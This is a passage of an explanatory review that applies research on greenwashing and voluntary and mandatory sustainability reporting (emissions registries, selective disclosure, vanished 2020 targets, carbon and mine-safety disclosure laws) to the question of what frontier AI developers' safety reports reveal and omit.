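In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the manager knows what he is hiding. Delmas and Burbano (2011), in *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, allow for less deliberate causes. They define greenwashing as poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about it. This definition excludes a good performer that hides one bad result, which Lyon and Maxwell would count as greenwashing. Delmas and Burbano also have no category for a poor performer that openly admits its record, because they assume this would be counterproductive, but Lyon and Maxwell's "informed browns" are a counterexample.

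Delmas and Burbano consider weak and uncertain regulation the key driver of greenwashing. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, brought 37 cases over environmental claims between 1990 and 2000, then none until 2009, when it brought five. Companies also found it hard to predict which claims the FTC would challenge. In one of the 2009 cases, the FTC objected to the retailer Kmart describing its disposable plates as biodegradable, because most rubbish goes to landfills, incinerators or recycling plants, where it can't biodegrade within a reasonably short time. The FTC conceded that even fruit or vegetables might not qualify as biodegradable by this standard.

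Customers and investors reward a green image, which tempts poor performers to claim one. Competitors add to the pressure. The bank UBS, for instance, adopted a more progressive climate policy after an internal report found that it lagged behind its rivals in making public commitments. UBS may have been sincere, but companies with nothing to back up their claims face the same pressure.

Causes inside the company can also make a report misleading without anyone planning to deceive. A marketing department may exaggerate because it rarely talks to the people who make the product. A chief executive may announce a change that a large organisation takes years to carry out. Managers also tend to overestimate their chances of success, and to make promises now but put off what it takes to keep them.

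Delmas and Burbano took most of these causes from general research on organisations and psychology. They didn't measure how much each contributes to greenwashing, so their emphasis on regulation is a judgement. They also warned that stricter rules could discourage useful environmental claims. Companies similarly stay silent in Lyon and Maxwell's model, and some managers do keep quiet about good work for fear of looking self-serving.

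### What the theories predict for AI developers

Conditions for unraveling are better for AI safety reports than for most sustainability reports, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models and specialists read their reports closely. If three developers publish results on a well-known biological weapons test and a fourth does not, readers will notice and suspect that the fourth got a bad result. Unraveling should therefore lead to fairly full disclosure of the tests that everybody expects, but much less disclosure of tests that a developer designed itself and never mentioned, because outsiders don't know to ask about them.

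AI developers also have good reasons to withhold some results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recognises that publication might help people misuse a model or give away trade secrets. A developer can also use either reason as an excuse to withhold an embarrassing result. The paper proposes several levels of disclosure, one of which would let researchers withhold material temporarily if they register that they are doing so and why. Readers would then at least know that a result existed and could ask about it.

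*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) is more pessimistic about voluntary disclosure. It argues that AI suppliers can promote favourable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks, and that they benefit from doing so unless enforceable rules prevent it. The paper takes this argument from earlier economic research and builds it into its experimental design, so the experiment is not independent evidence that AI developers behave this way.

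In Lyon and Maxwell's model, close scrutiny makes selective disclosure riskier. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) suggests requiring a developer's model card, usage policy and licence to agree with one another. This would increase the risk by making an omission in one of them harder to sustain. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts that a developer with a poor reputation and an extensive testing programme would respond by reporting candidly, while one with an excellent reputation and little testing would disclose less. The second developer could hardly launch a major AI model without any safety report, so it would probably leave a topic out of the report instead.

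Frontier developers test their models extensively, which favours candour, but they also decide how hard to look for problems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, because they might have to disclose what they find. Lyon and Maxwell identified the same problem with environmental management systems. A penalty for hiding bad results may lead developers to test less, and so find fewer bad results, unless something also obliges them to run the tests.

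Making candour safer for companies is an alternative to penalising concealment. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested legal safe harbours to protect companies that disclose risks early. They thought companies might otherwise have strong reasons to suppress such information. In the worked example, a safe harbour would raise the value of full disclosure above 0. If that value rose above 2, a harsh penalty would produce candour even with readers' beliefs fixed.

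Signalling theory predicts that the developer with the safest models will publish the most, especially evidence that a less careful rival couldn't match, such as good results from independent testers. Legitimacy theory predicts that the most heavily criticised developer will publish the most, and that reports will grow after an accident or when legislators threaten to act. Comparing developers won't show which theory is right, because there are few of them and AI safety has no common unit. It would be more informative to track whether one developer's reports expand when its safety results improve or when it gets into trouble.

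If Delmas and Burbano are right, developers will copy one another's safety claims and exaggerate more where the law is weak or unclear. Their account also predicts that a developer's most misleading statements may appear outside its safety report. The staff who test a model know its failures, but the staff who write the launch announcement may not, so a candid system card could accompany a misleading announcement that far more people read.

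## What did voluntary sustainability reports reveal and hide?

Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts that many companies with mixed results will publish the good ones and withhold the bad. Readers can't tell from a report alone what it omits, so researchers have compared reports with other evidence, such as fuel records, pollution estimates and companies' earlier promises. They found many reports that made a company look better than it was, but also more candour than the word "greenwashing" suggests, especially among heavy polluters.

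### Reported cuts and actual emissions

The Energy Policy Act of 1992 led the US Department of Energy to create a registry where companies could voluntarily report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. Companies had both financial and reputational reasons to take part. In 2002 the White House promised transferable credits to companies that could show real reductions, according to Lewis (2025) in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*.

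*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared what electric utilities reported to the registry with what they actually emitted. This was possible because utilities must also give detailed fuel data to a federal regulator, and the fuel a plant burns largely determines its carbon dioxide emissions. As a group, the utilities in the registry reported reductions while their emissions rose. Emissions from utilities outside the registry fell.

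According to *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), a University of Michigan press release about an earlier draft of the study, the researchers examined 550 reports covering eight years. In 323 of them, or 59 percent, the utility's emissions had actually gone up. Lyon said the companies weren't lying but were taking advantage of lax rules.

An invented example shows how those rules worked. Suppose a utility emitted 10.0 million tonnes in 1987, 10.4 million in 1988, 11.2 million in 1989 and 10.3 million in 1990, and now emits 11.0 million. It could report a reduction in any of these ways:

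- **By reporting on a single project.** The utility refits one plant, which saves 0.2 million tonnes, and reports only that. It needn't mention the plants that burned more coal.
- **By choosing a convenient year.** The rules allowed any year from 1987 to 1990 as the baseline, or an average of those years. Emissions are up 0.7 million tonnes on 1990 but down 0.2 million on 1989.
- **By using a hypothetical baseline.** The utility estimates that it would have emitted 11.5 million tonnes without its energy-saving programmes, and reports a reduction of 0.5 million.

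The hypothetical baseline is useful because an energy-saving programme can do some good even while total emissions grow. But the company estimates the baseline itself, and a reader who sees only the "reduction" will probably think that emissions fell. According to testimony from NRDC, an American environmental group, by 1999 100 power companies had reported reductions from more than 450 projects, while the industry's carbon dioxide emissions were 20.3 percent above their 1990 level.

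Kim and Lyon's results are stronger evidence about the reports than about how well the utilities behaved. Participants tended to be large and, according to the press release, faced growing demand, which would raise emissions even at a well-run utility. Joining the registry had no significant effect on changes in a company's carbon intensity (its emissions relative to output). The study also covers one industry under unusually permissive rules. The Department of Energy tightened them in 2006 and required participants to report reductions for the whole company.

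Utilities found ways to report carbon cuts without any real drop in emissions. E&E News' *'Unrig the data.' How utilities embellish carbon cuts* describes how American Electric Power sold Gavin, one of the country's most polluting coal plants, but left its emissions in the totals for earlier years. This made the sale look like a large cut in emissions, but the plant kept running under its new owners.

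### Disclosed and undisclosed harm

A company can also report accurate figures for its minor impacts and leave out the major ones. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis and Toffel measured how often 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries did this between 2004 and 2007. The figures below come from their working paper, which became a journal article in 2016 with Zhou as a third author.

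They bought data from Trucost, a firm that estimates the environmental damage companies cause. Trucost first identifies which kinds of pollution and resource use are relevant to a company's industries, out of more than 700 that it tracks. It then estimates the quantity of each from the company's revenue and puts a price on the damage, such as $31 for a ton of greenhouse gas. From these data Marquis and Toffel took two ratios:

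- The absolute disclosure ratio is the share of relevant indicators for which the company publishes a worldwide figure.
- The weighted disclosure ratio is the share of the company's total estimated damage that those published indicators account for.

The selective disclosure score is the share of a company's relevant pollutants that it discloses (the absolute ratio) minus the share of its damage that those disclosed pollutants cause (the weighted ratio). In one example, a railway company discloses 22 of its 27 relevant pollutants, so its absolute ratio is 0.81. Those 22 pollutants cause only 51 percent of its damage, so its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A positive score means a company disclosed its milder impacts and left out the worse ones. A negative score means the opposite.

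The average score was −0.10, meaning that companies tended to disclose their more harmful impacts. Scores varied widely, from −0.94 to 0.63, so some companies were highly selective. A negative score doesn't prove candour. Marquis and Toffel point out that a cement maker could publish only its greenhouse gas emissions and still get a low score, because those emissions are its largest impact. A company that publishes nothing scores zero, the same as one that publishes everything, but excluding companies that published nothing barely changed the results.

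The study mainly aimed to find out what makes companies less selective. More damaging companies had lower selectivity scores. A one-standard-deviation increase in damage went with a fall of about 0.1 in the score, nearly half a standard deviation. Marquis and Toffel's explanation is that heavy polluters expect campaigners and journalists to examine their reports, and fear being caught. In support of this, the difference between more and less damaging companies was larger in countries with more environmental groups per person, and in countries with stronger civil liberties.

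However, neither of these conditions made a detectable difference to companies overall. Outside scrutiny seems to have mattered mainly for companies that already had reason to worry about it. Companies with contact with other countries also tended to report less selectively. For example, companies listed on a foreign stock exchange had an average score of −0.106, compared with −0.051 for the rest.

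These are correlations. Trucost's damage estimates went into both the selective disclosure score and the measure of how damaging a company was, so some of the link between the two measures could come from how Trucost makes its estimates. Marquis and Toffel also couldn't observe motives, and they accept that some companies may have been selective by accident.

### Vague and promotional writing

Much of a sustainability report is prose, which can mislead even when the report includes every required figure. In *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), Bingler, Kraus and Leippold studied companies that had declared support for the TCFD's recommendations on climate disclosure. They trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to recognise climate-risk disclosures so that they could analyse far more text than people could read.

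They concluded that support for the TCFD was mostly talk. Companies often rearranged information they already published to fit the TCFD's headings, and favoured the headings whose disclosures were least material. For instance, naming the board committee that oversees climate risk reveals little, but estimating what a carbon tax would cost the company may alarm investors. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* also found evidence that financial materiality affects how companies with poor environmental records handle disclosure.

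*How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) looked at annual reports from companies in the MSCI World index of large firms in developed countries. It measured cheap talk by comparing the number of precise climate commitments with the number of imprecise ones. "We will cut emissions from our factories by 30 percent by 2030" is precise, while "we aim to be a leader in the low-carbon transition" is not. Only targeted engagement, in which investors press particular companies on climate, was associated with less cheap talk. An earlier version (Leippold, Bingler and colleagues, 2022) used 14,584 reports from 2010 to 2020 and stated that engagement "effectively" reduces cheap talk. The later version reports only an association, which is the safer reading because investors may choose to engage with companies already willing to make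 precise commitments.

The most comprehensive study of the text of these reports is Hajin Kim, Li and colleagues' *What Do Sustainability Disclosures Disclose?* (2026). It covers more than 15,000 documents that over 2,100 US companies published between 1998 and 2023. All the companies belong to the Russell 3000, an index of most listed American firms. The researchers used large language models to record which frameworks each document followed, whether an outside party had given assurance, and how many tables and figures it contained. They also scored the sentences on four qualities that readers of these reports have asked for or complained about:

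- **Specificity:** whether the text makes concrete statements or general ones.
- **Quantity:** how much of the text contains numerical evidence.
- **Promotion:** how much of it is what the researchers call "fluff". They modelled this measure on puffery, the legal term for boasts too vague for anyone to rely on.
- **Bad news:** how often the company discloses something against its own interest.

Reporting spread quickly after 2015, and reports got longer. On average they also became less specific, less quantitative and more promotional, even though they contained more tables and figures. Part of this change came from the many companies that published thin first reports. But reports from companies that had been reporting for years also became less specific and less quantitative.

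It's less clear how much information readers lost. Suppose a report grows from 200 sentences to 400, and the number of sentences containing figures rises from 50 to 80. The share with figures drops from 25 to 20 percent, but the reader gets 30 more sentences of numerical evidence. Some figures may also have moved from the prose into tables. The trend still matters, because useful facts are harder to find in a longer and vaguer report.

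Kim reports in *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose*, a summary of the study for a Harvard Law School forum, that companies get only slightly better at reporting with practice. Companies that have reported for longer publish more specific and less promotional reports, with more numbers and more bad news, but most of this difference reflects which companies started early. When the researchers followed the same company over time and allowed for general trends, they found less fluff, more tables and slightly more specific text, but these improvements were small and confined to the first few years.

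The researchers also tested whether reports changed when a company adopted a voluntary framework, by comparing it with companies that had not yet done so. The clearest associations were mixed:

| Framework | Reports improved | Reports got worse |
|---|---|---|
| GRI | More tables | Less quantitative text |
| SASB | Less promotional text | Less quantitative text |
| TCFD | Less promotional text, more bad news | No clear association |

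Hajin Kim and her co-authors stress that these associations are not causal effects. A company may adopt the TCFD's framework because it has already decided to be more open about climate risk, in which case that decision could explain the association. The researchers also chose the four measures themselves, since no objective measure of a report's quality exists, and they don't know which qualities matter most to which readers.

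Their result for the TCFD looks more favourable than Bingler and colleagues' verdict of cheap talk, but both can be right. A company might admit more bad news than before and still leave out the facts that matter most to investors. The studies also differ in which companies they cover and what they count as good disclosure.

### Why publishing spread faster than candour

Hajin Kim and her co-authors explain their findings using the legal distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and anyone with a speedometer can tell whether a driver broke it. A duty to drive carefully is a standard, and people may disagree about whether a driver met it.

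Some steps in sustainability reporting, such as publishing a report or naming a framework, resemble rules because a company either takes them or doesn't. Outsiders notice when a company skips these steps, which hurts its reputation, and most large companies have now taken them. *Disclosure Standards for Corporate Social Responsibility* (Xiong, 2025) cites a survey in which 96 percent of the world's 250 largest companies reported on sustainability and 95 percent published a carbon target.

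Whether a report says enough is a matter of judgment. Readers disagree about how specific a discussion of water use should be, or how much bad news an honest company would include, so critics find it harder to shame a company for a vague report than for a missing one. This fits the unraveling argument, in which silence hurts a company only if readers know what it could have published.

Companies also have little reason to stop at one framework. More than 80 percent of the reports that followed GRI in 2022 also followed SASB, although the two frameworks were written for different readers. Companies may be collecting frameworks as badges, but their reports changed in different ways depending on which framework they adopted. Hajin Kim and her co-authors take this as a sign that frameworks may influence what companies write, since one would expect similar changes under any framework if they were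 only badges.

One proposed remedy is firmer agreement on what good disclosure looks like for each topic. An instruction to "discuss your climate risks" leaves nearly everything to the company, whereas "state your emissions in tonnes for every plant" is close to a rule. The same proposal would have companies say how closely they follow a framework. GRI already distinguishes reports "in accordance with" its standards from those only "with reference to" them.

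### What happened to the targets for 2020

A target is one of the easier claims to check, because the company sets both the number and the deadline. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had reported emissions targets ending in 2020 in CDP's climate questionnaire. The study included only targets that lasted more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of either the company's own emissions or the emissions from the energy it bought.

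| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

A target "disappeared" if the company kept answering CDP's questionnaire but stopped mentioning the target without having reported meeting it. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. When 2020 arrived, the airline's financial statements didn't mention its target for that year, and it had set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

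Some companies probably dropped a target because they expected to miss it. Of the companies that dropped a target for total emissions, 63.2 percent would have missed it, judging by the emissions they disclosed. Only 15 percent of the companies stopped reporting their target in 2020, so the pandemic was not the main cause. But more than a third would have met theirs, so concealment can't explain every case. Some companies had replaced an old target with a more ambitious one. In the energy sector, about 39 percent of companies had targets that disappeared, and only two companies admitted missing theirs.

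The 88 companies that missed their targets provide the clearest evidence of selective disclosure. They knew they had missed them, because they had told CDP. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of these companies, and only 26 of the reports acknowledged the failure. Sixteen used plain words such as "failed" or "missed". Twelve companies in the whole sample issued press releases about a target's outcome, and all 12 had met their targets.

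News organisations covered only three of the 88 failures, and all three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. Jiang and colleagues found no significant stock market reaction after companies missed their targets. They also found no general fall in environmental ratings, worsening of media coverage or increase in environmental proposals from shareholders. Companies' environmental ratings and media coverage had, however, improved when they first announced the targets.

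Companies that admitted their failures may even have fared worse than those that stayed silent. FedEx and Kraft Heinz were two of the three companies whose failures reached the news. Over the days around the articles, FedEx's shares fell about 4 percent and Kraft Heinz's about 6 percent, relative to their expected performance. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are weak evidence, and other news may have moved the shares. But in Lyon and Maxwell's model activists punish concealment, whereas the companies that attracted attention here were the ones that had admitted their failures.

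As in Marquis and Toffel's study, companies behaved better under more outside scrutiny. Targets disappeared less often in countries with a freer press and among companies whose emissions got more coverage, but more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies in those countries may face more pressure to succeed, which makes dropping a target more attractive than missing it. Alternatively, companies in other countries may have made less reliable claims of success.

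The figure of 60.8 percent could be too high, because companies reported their own progress. Companies that set targets for 2020 were also more valuable and had better environmental records than other companies that responded to CDP, so the results may not apply to those others.

### Voluntary reporting as a trial for law

Defenders of voluntary reporting can accept most of this evidence and still argue that the reports were useful. Hajin Kim and her co-authors suggest that voluntary reporting may bring new topics to light and test measures that legislators can later turn into rules. SASB's industry standards, for example, fed into the ISSB standards that governments are now adopting. Without this groundwork, legislators might have required figures that companies couldn't produce or nobody wanted.

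The Energy Department's registry partly supports this defence. Critics exposed weaknesses in its rules, and the department fixed some of them. But the department had decided in 2005 that it lacked the authority to award the promised credits, and in May 2025 it proposed rescinding the registry's reporting rules. Lewis, who works for a think tank that opposes climate regulation, also believes the rules could make a later law easier to write, and describes them as a "turnkey operating system" for a future Congress.

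A trial is only useful if somebody can tell when a measure has failed. Kim and Lyon could tell that the registry had failed because the law required utilities to report their fuel use. Without those records, the reductions reported to the registry might have looked like a success. Kim and Lyon concluded that mandatory reporting with consistent standards was the only real solution. Jiang and colleagues likewise wanted companies to disclose their targets and report progress every year, as the SEC's climate rule would have required.

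### How secure the findings are

Companies leave missed targets out of their reports. This is the best-established failing because the evidence comes from the same companies' disclosures to CDP. Kim and Lyon's finding that utilities reported reductions while their emissions rose is about as well supported, because it relies on compulsory fuel records, but it covers one industry under rules that no longer apply. There is also strong evidence that many targets disappeared, but not that companies meant to hide a failure in each case.

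The evidence on selective disclosure across countries is less direct because Marquis and Toffel relied on a model of each company's pollution, and pricing environmental damage differently would change the scores. Their result is still some evidence against the idea that companies generally publish their mildest impacts and hide the rest.

All the evidence that reports became vaguer and more promotional comes from proxy measures. The trend is probably real, since the sample is large and even experienced reporters show it. But vague language doesn't prove that a company is hiding something, and a company may still omit the most important number from a precise report.

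## Did mandatory reporting change what companies did?

Kim and Lyon wanted mandatory reporting because voluntary reports had misled readers. Governments that require reporting often also hope it will lead companies to lower emissions or prevent injuries. Economists who measured such effects under several reporting laws found that companies did change their conduct, but usually only modestly. In one of the best-measured cases, the effect faded after about two years.

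### Better reports and changed conduct

A law can improve companies' reports without changing what they do. A steelmaker that used to hide its emissions may start to publish them accurately and still emit just as much. Companies can also change what they do when the reports contain nothing new, as US mine owners did when they had to repeat safety records that were already public in their financial filings.

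Some reporting requirements achieve very little. US securities law forbids companies to leave out facts that are material to investors, yet in 2017 SASB judged that about half of the companies registered with the SEC gave only generic sustainability information in their filings. A statement such as "Changes in environmental law could affect our business" is true of almost any company. The EU's 2014 directive prescribed no reporting framework, which left room for similar boilerplate.

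Mandatory reporting is supposed to change what companies do through the people who read the reports. Investors, customers or employees see a bad figure and think less of the company. Managers expect this, so they try to improve the figure before the next report. If nobody reads the report, or its readers can't do anything about it, managers don't have this reason to act.

### How researchers estimate the effect of a law

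Emissions may fall after a reporting law for unrelated reasons, such as a recession or cheaper natural gas. Most studies therefore use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change among companies that had to report with the change among similar companies that did not. In this invented example, emissions are in thousands of tonnes:

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
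|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that had to report | 100 | 85 | −15% |
| Companies that did not | 200 | 186 | −7% |

The companies that didn't have to report show what would probably have happened without the requirement. Subtracting their change from that of the companies that had to report gives an estimated effect of −15 − (−7) = −8 percentage points.

The method assumes that without the law, the two groups' emissions would have changed by the same percentage, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups' emissions followed similar trends in earlier years and whether anything else affected only one group around when the law took effect.

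### Greenhouse gas reporting in Britain

In 2013 the UK began requiring listed British companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Much of this information was already public, because large industrial plants covered by the EU's carbon market had to report their emissions to an open register after accredited verifiers checked them. But anyone who wanted a company's total had to find out which plants it owned and add up the figures.

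*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) uses the register to compare 24 British companies with just over 100 listed companies elsewhere in the EU between 2009 and 2018. It leaves out power stations because Britain also introduced an extra carbon charge on electricity producers in 2013.

The British companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others. Their emissions per unit of sales fell by about 10 percent, so they were not simply producing less. Their profit margins did not change significantly. However, the two groups' emissions converged again after about two years.

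The single figure understates the uncertainty about the size of the effect. In an earlier version, Downar and colleagues (2020) estimated a cut of 14 to 18 percent and a 9 percent rise in production costs, which higher sales almost offset. The published estimate excludes plants that closed, even temporarily, because the researchers thought the closures were probably unrelated to the reporting duty. If every closure were a response to the duty, the effect would be roughly 25 percent.

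Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, put the effect of the same law at about 16 percent. They relied on figures that companies had voluntarily reported to CDP and on commercial estimates, so the 8 percent based on verified emissions is the safer number. Their study is more useful for explaining the cuts, which they attribute to pressure from institutional investors, other stakeholders and competitors. They also report that share prices reacted to the new figures, with unusually high returns for companies that disclosed low emissions for their industry and unusually low returns for those that disclosed high ones.

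### Greenhouse gas reporting in the United States

American factories seem to have responded mainly to their competitors' figures and to the threat of legislation. In 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began requiring more than 6,200 industrial facilities to measure their greenhouse gas emissions. Together, these facilities produced about half the country's emissions. The EPA received their first reports in 2011 and published them in January 2012.

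Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, used this delay to separate the effect of measuring emissions from the effect of publishing them. He compared US facilities with Canadian ones, some of which had been disclosing emissions since 2004. After publication, emissions from the US facilities fell by 7.9 percent relative to the Canadian ones. He found no significant drop when facilities began to measure their emissions and report them only to the agency. This result is weaker because he had to estimate the facilities' emissions before 2010.

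Tomar's explanation is benchmarking. The manager of a cement plant often knows roughly how much cement a local rival makes. Once the rival's emissions are public, the manager can work out whether their own plant burns more fuel per tonne and, if it does, may look for ways to catch up.

Tomar tested this by comparing emissions figures that were already public with figures that were not. In 2012 managers could see their rivals' emissions for 2010 but not yet for 2011. Facilities that had emitted more than their peers in 2010, relative to production, made larger cuts in 2012. Once he took the 2010 figures into account, the 2011 figures did not predict the cuts. If dirtier plants had just been catching up as technology improved, the more recent figures should have predicted the cuts better.

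Facilities in states whose senators supported climate legislation cut their emissions by about 5 percentage points more than other facilities did. Tomar thinks this was because their owners were worried about future laws. He found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. In a blog post about the study, Tomar (2023) acknowledged that other researchers' results are consistent with investor scrutiny, so the SEC's climate rule might have reduced emissions in a different way.

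Canada is an imperfect comparison because fracking had made natural gas cheaper in the United States, and burning gas produces less carbon dioxide than burning oil. Tomar adjusted for regional gas prices, but only a tenth of his sample was Canadian, and some industries had no Canadian facilities. But the cuts were concentrated in industries such as cement, where production is hard to move abroad, so facilities were probably not just shifting their emissions to other countries.

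### Mine safety

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a financial reform law, requires mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, so the law only put them where investors would see them.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not. The study covered 151 registered owners, according to Woody's commentary on that version, *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. Safety citations per inspection hour fell by about 11 percent, and injuries fell by 13 percent. Productivity also fell, which suggests that the mines gave up some output for safety.

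The most likely reason is that investors became more aware of safety problems. An early version, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems*, looked at what happened when a company disclosed an "imminent danger order", which an inspector issues when someone in a mine is about to get hurt. The company's value fell by 0.39 percent on average, or $3.9 million for a company worth $1 billion.

Together with the British study, this is good evidence that where a company publishes a fact can matter, even if readers could already have found it elsewhere with some effort. It also helps that government inspectors write the citations, so a mine owner can't make that part of its record look better by softening the wording.

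### Broader duties in China and the EU

Carbon and mine-safety laws require companies to report a few specific figures. China's 2008 mandate was much broader. It required some listed companies to report on their corporate social responsibility (CSR), which means much the same as ESG. The mandate applied to companies in the Shanghai exchange's Corporate Governance Index and the Shenzhen 100 Index, according to HKUST's *CSR when companies pay and society benefits* (2019).

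The mandate did not require companies to spend anything on CSR. *The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities* (Chen, Hung and Wang, 2018) found that their profitability still fell relative to other companies'. The cities that the mandate affected most also had less water pollution and sulphur dioxide. Both results fit the idea that companies spent money on cleaning up because officials and campaigners could now put pressure on them. But factories outside the mandate also contribute to a city's pollution, so the link to particular companies is less direct than in the British and American studies.

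Shareholders appear to have paid for the improvement. Shah, Akbar and Zhu, in *Mandatory CSR disclosure, institutional ownership and firm value*, studied a longer period, 2003 to 2020, and also associated mandatory disclosure in China with lower company values. The drop was smaller at companies with more institutional shareholders. A fall in profits counts against the claim that reporting duties always pay for themselves. It doesn't make such a law a mistake, since the companies' pollution had previously been harming their neighbours.

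Another Chinese rule required some companies to report what they had done to relieve poverty, in addition to their general ESG reporting. Jiang, Kang and colleagues found in *The Externalities of Mandatory ESG Disclosure* that these companies spent significantly more on poverty relief but also polluted more, which was probably unintended. The increase in pollution was concentrated in companies that were short of money or faced fierce competition. These companies may have paid for poverty relief by spending less on pollution control.

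*Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann, 2022) examined the EU's 2014 directive on corporate social responsibility (CSR) reporting. It found that companies covered by the directive increased their CSR activities, starting before the first compulsory reports, which covered the 2017 financial year. Most of the increase came from companies that had previously done and reported little. These companies may have expected unflattering comparisons and wanted something to report. Because companies acted early, a study that treated 2016 as an unaffected year would underestimate the effect.

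An increase in CSR activities is weaker evidence than a fall in emissions, because a company can adopt a policy or start a programme that achieves very little. It is still the most relevant evidence for the EU's decision to cut back the CSRD, because it concerns the Non-Financial Reporting Directive, which the CSRD replaced. It suggests that compulsory reporting had some benefit beyond the reports themselves, but it doesn't show how large that benefit was or whether it was worth what companies spent.

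The CSRD has had too little time to show real effects. Anyone who studies the first companies to report under it will have to separate the effect of having to report from the effect of expecting to be exempted.

### Selling the plant instead of cleaning it up

A company can lower its reported pollution by selling the plant that causes it. *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) examines what happened to polluting American plants after their owners sold them. It tracks the plants using EPA pollution data, according to Gies College of Business (2025), where Xu teaches.

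The plants did not pollute less after the sale. The buyers faced weaker environmental pressure and were often suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners of the seller, so the seller could keep doing business with a plant it was no longer responsible for. After selling, companies promoted their sustainability policies in calls with investors, received higher ESG ratings and spent less on complying with environmental rules.

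Duchin and colleagues found that companies tended to sell polluting plants after environmental risk incidents, not after a new reporting law. The companies were responding to environmental pressure in general, so the study doesn't show that mandatory reporting fails. It does show how a company could satisfy the readers of its reports without reducing pollution. In a research brief, the researchers add that most of their findings did not hold for sales of cleaner plants, so the pattern is unlikely to be common to all asset sales.

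Downar and colleagues excluded plants that changed hands, so plant sales can't explain the emissions cuts they measured in Britain. The exclusion also means their study can't show how many companies responded to the law by selling plants. A British company could reduce its measured emissions by shutting down its own generator and buying electricity instead. The researchers could not rule out that companies moved some emissions to plants outside Europe, although they cite research that found no sign of such shifts.

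These studies also measure only a small part of total emissions. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites a CDP estimate that emissions from a company's suppliers and customers are on average 11.4 times those from its own operations and purchased energy. At that ratio, an 8 percent cut in the company's own emissions reduces the total by less than 1 percent. The ratio is probably lower in heavy industry, where the plants themselves emit so much. But a law that covers only a company's own emissions gives it a reason to outsource high-emission work.

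### When reporting laws change conduct

Downar and colleagues use a list of conditions, from a 2019 survey by Hombach and Sellhorn, for mandatory reporting to change what companies do. The law has to define the figures precisely, make companies comply, and give the public new information or at least make existing information easier to find. The information must matter to the company's value, and managers must be able and willing to improve the figures. In practice, a reporting law needs a measurable quantity, an audience that can act on it, and enforcement.

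Good evidence supports requiring companies to measure something. The clearest real effects are on greenhouse gas emissions and mining injuries. However, researchers can detect an effect only where good records exist, so they have learned much less about laws on vaguer subjects. Those laws may have changed conduct in ways that nobody could measure. A law that requires companies to measure only one thing may also lead them to neglect others, as seems to have happened with poverty relief in China.

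The audience that matters can differ from case to case. Mine owners had reason to worry about investors, and American factories seem to have learned from one another. Reports may change what a company does even if most of the public never reads them, provided that people with influence over the company do, or that companies learn from each other's reports.

The evidence on enforcement is less clear. British directors can be fined if they fail to take reasonable steps to comply. The EPA could impose penalties of up to $37,500 a day, but it had taken no enforcement action under the programme when Tomar published his study. Facilities certified their own reports, though the agency ran electronic checks and questioned odd results. Emissions fell without enforcement action, but penalties may matter more where a duty is vague, because a company can then comply with boilerplate, and where the company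 has more to gain from a false figure.

Whether a law on AI safety reports could meet these conditions depends partly on what it requires developers to report. Serious incidents and promised tests that a developer skipped are easy to count, but the danger a model poses is much harder to measure.

Frontier developers are few and read one another's system cards, so one with weak safeguards might copy a better rival, as the cement plants seem to have done. A developer might also find that its rivals do less testing than it does, and cut back. Governments could be another audience, especially for results too dangerous to publish. Tomar's finding that confidential reporting had no detectable effect is discouraging, but the EPA was collecting data for possible future rules and could not order a plant to cut its emissions because of what it had reported. Developers might respond differently to an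 agency that could delay a model's release, but they might improve only the results the agency asked to see, without making the model safer.

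## What do AI safety reports disclose, and what do they leave out?

Frontier developers publish long accounts of how they test their models, including some results that embarrass them. They explain much less clearly how they use those results to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. They also leave out most of what went into the model, and usually disclose little about models they use only inside the company.

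### From model cards to risk reports

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and other AI researchers proposed that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with each trained model. The card would cover the model's intended use, the data used to evaluate it and any ethical considerations. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) traces how model cards grew into public arguments for releasing a model.

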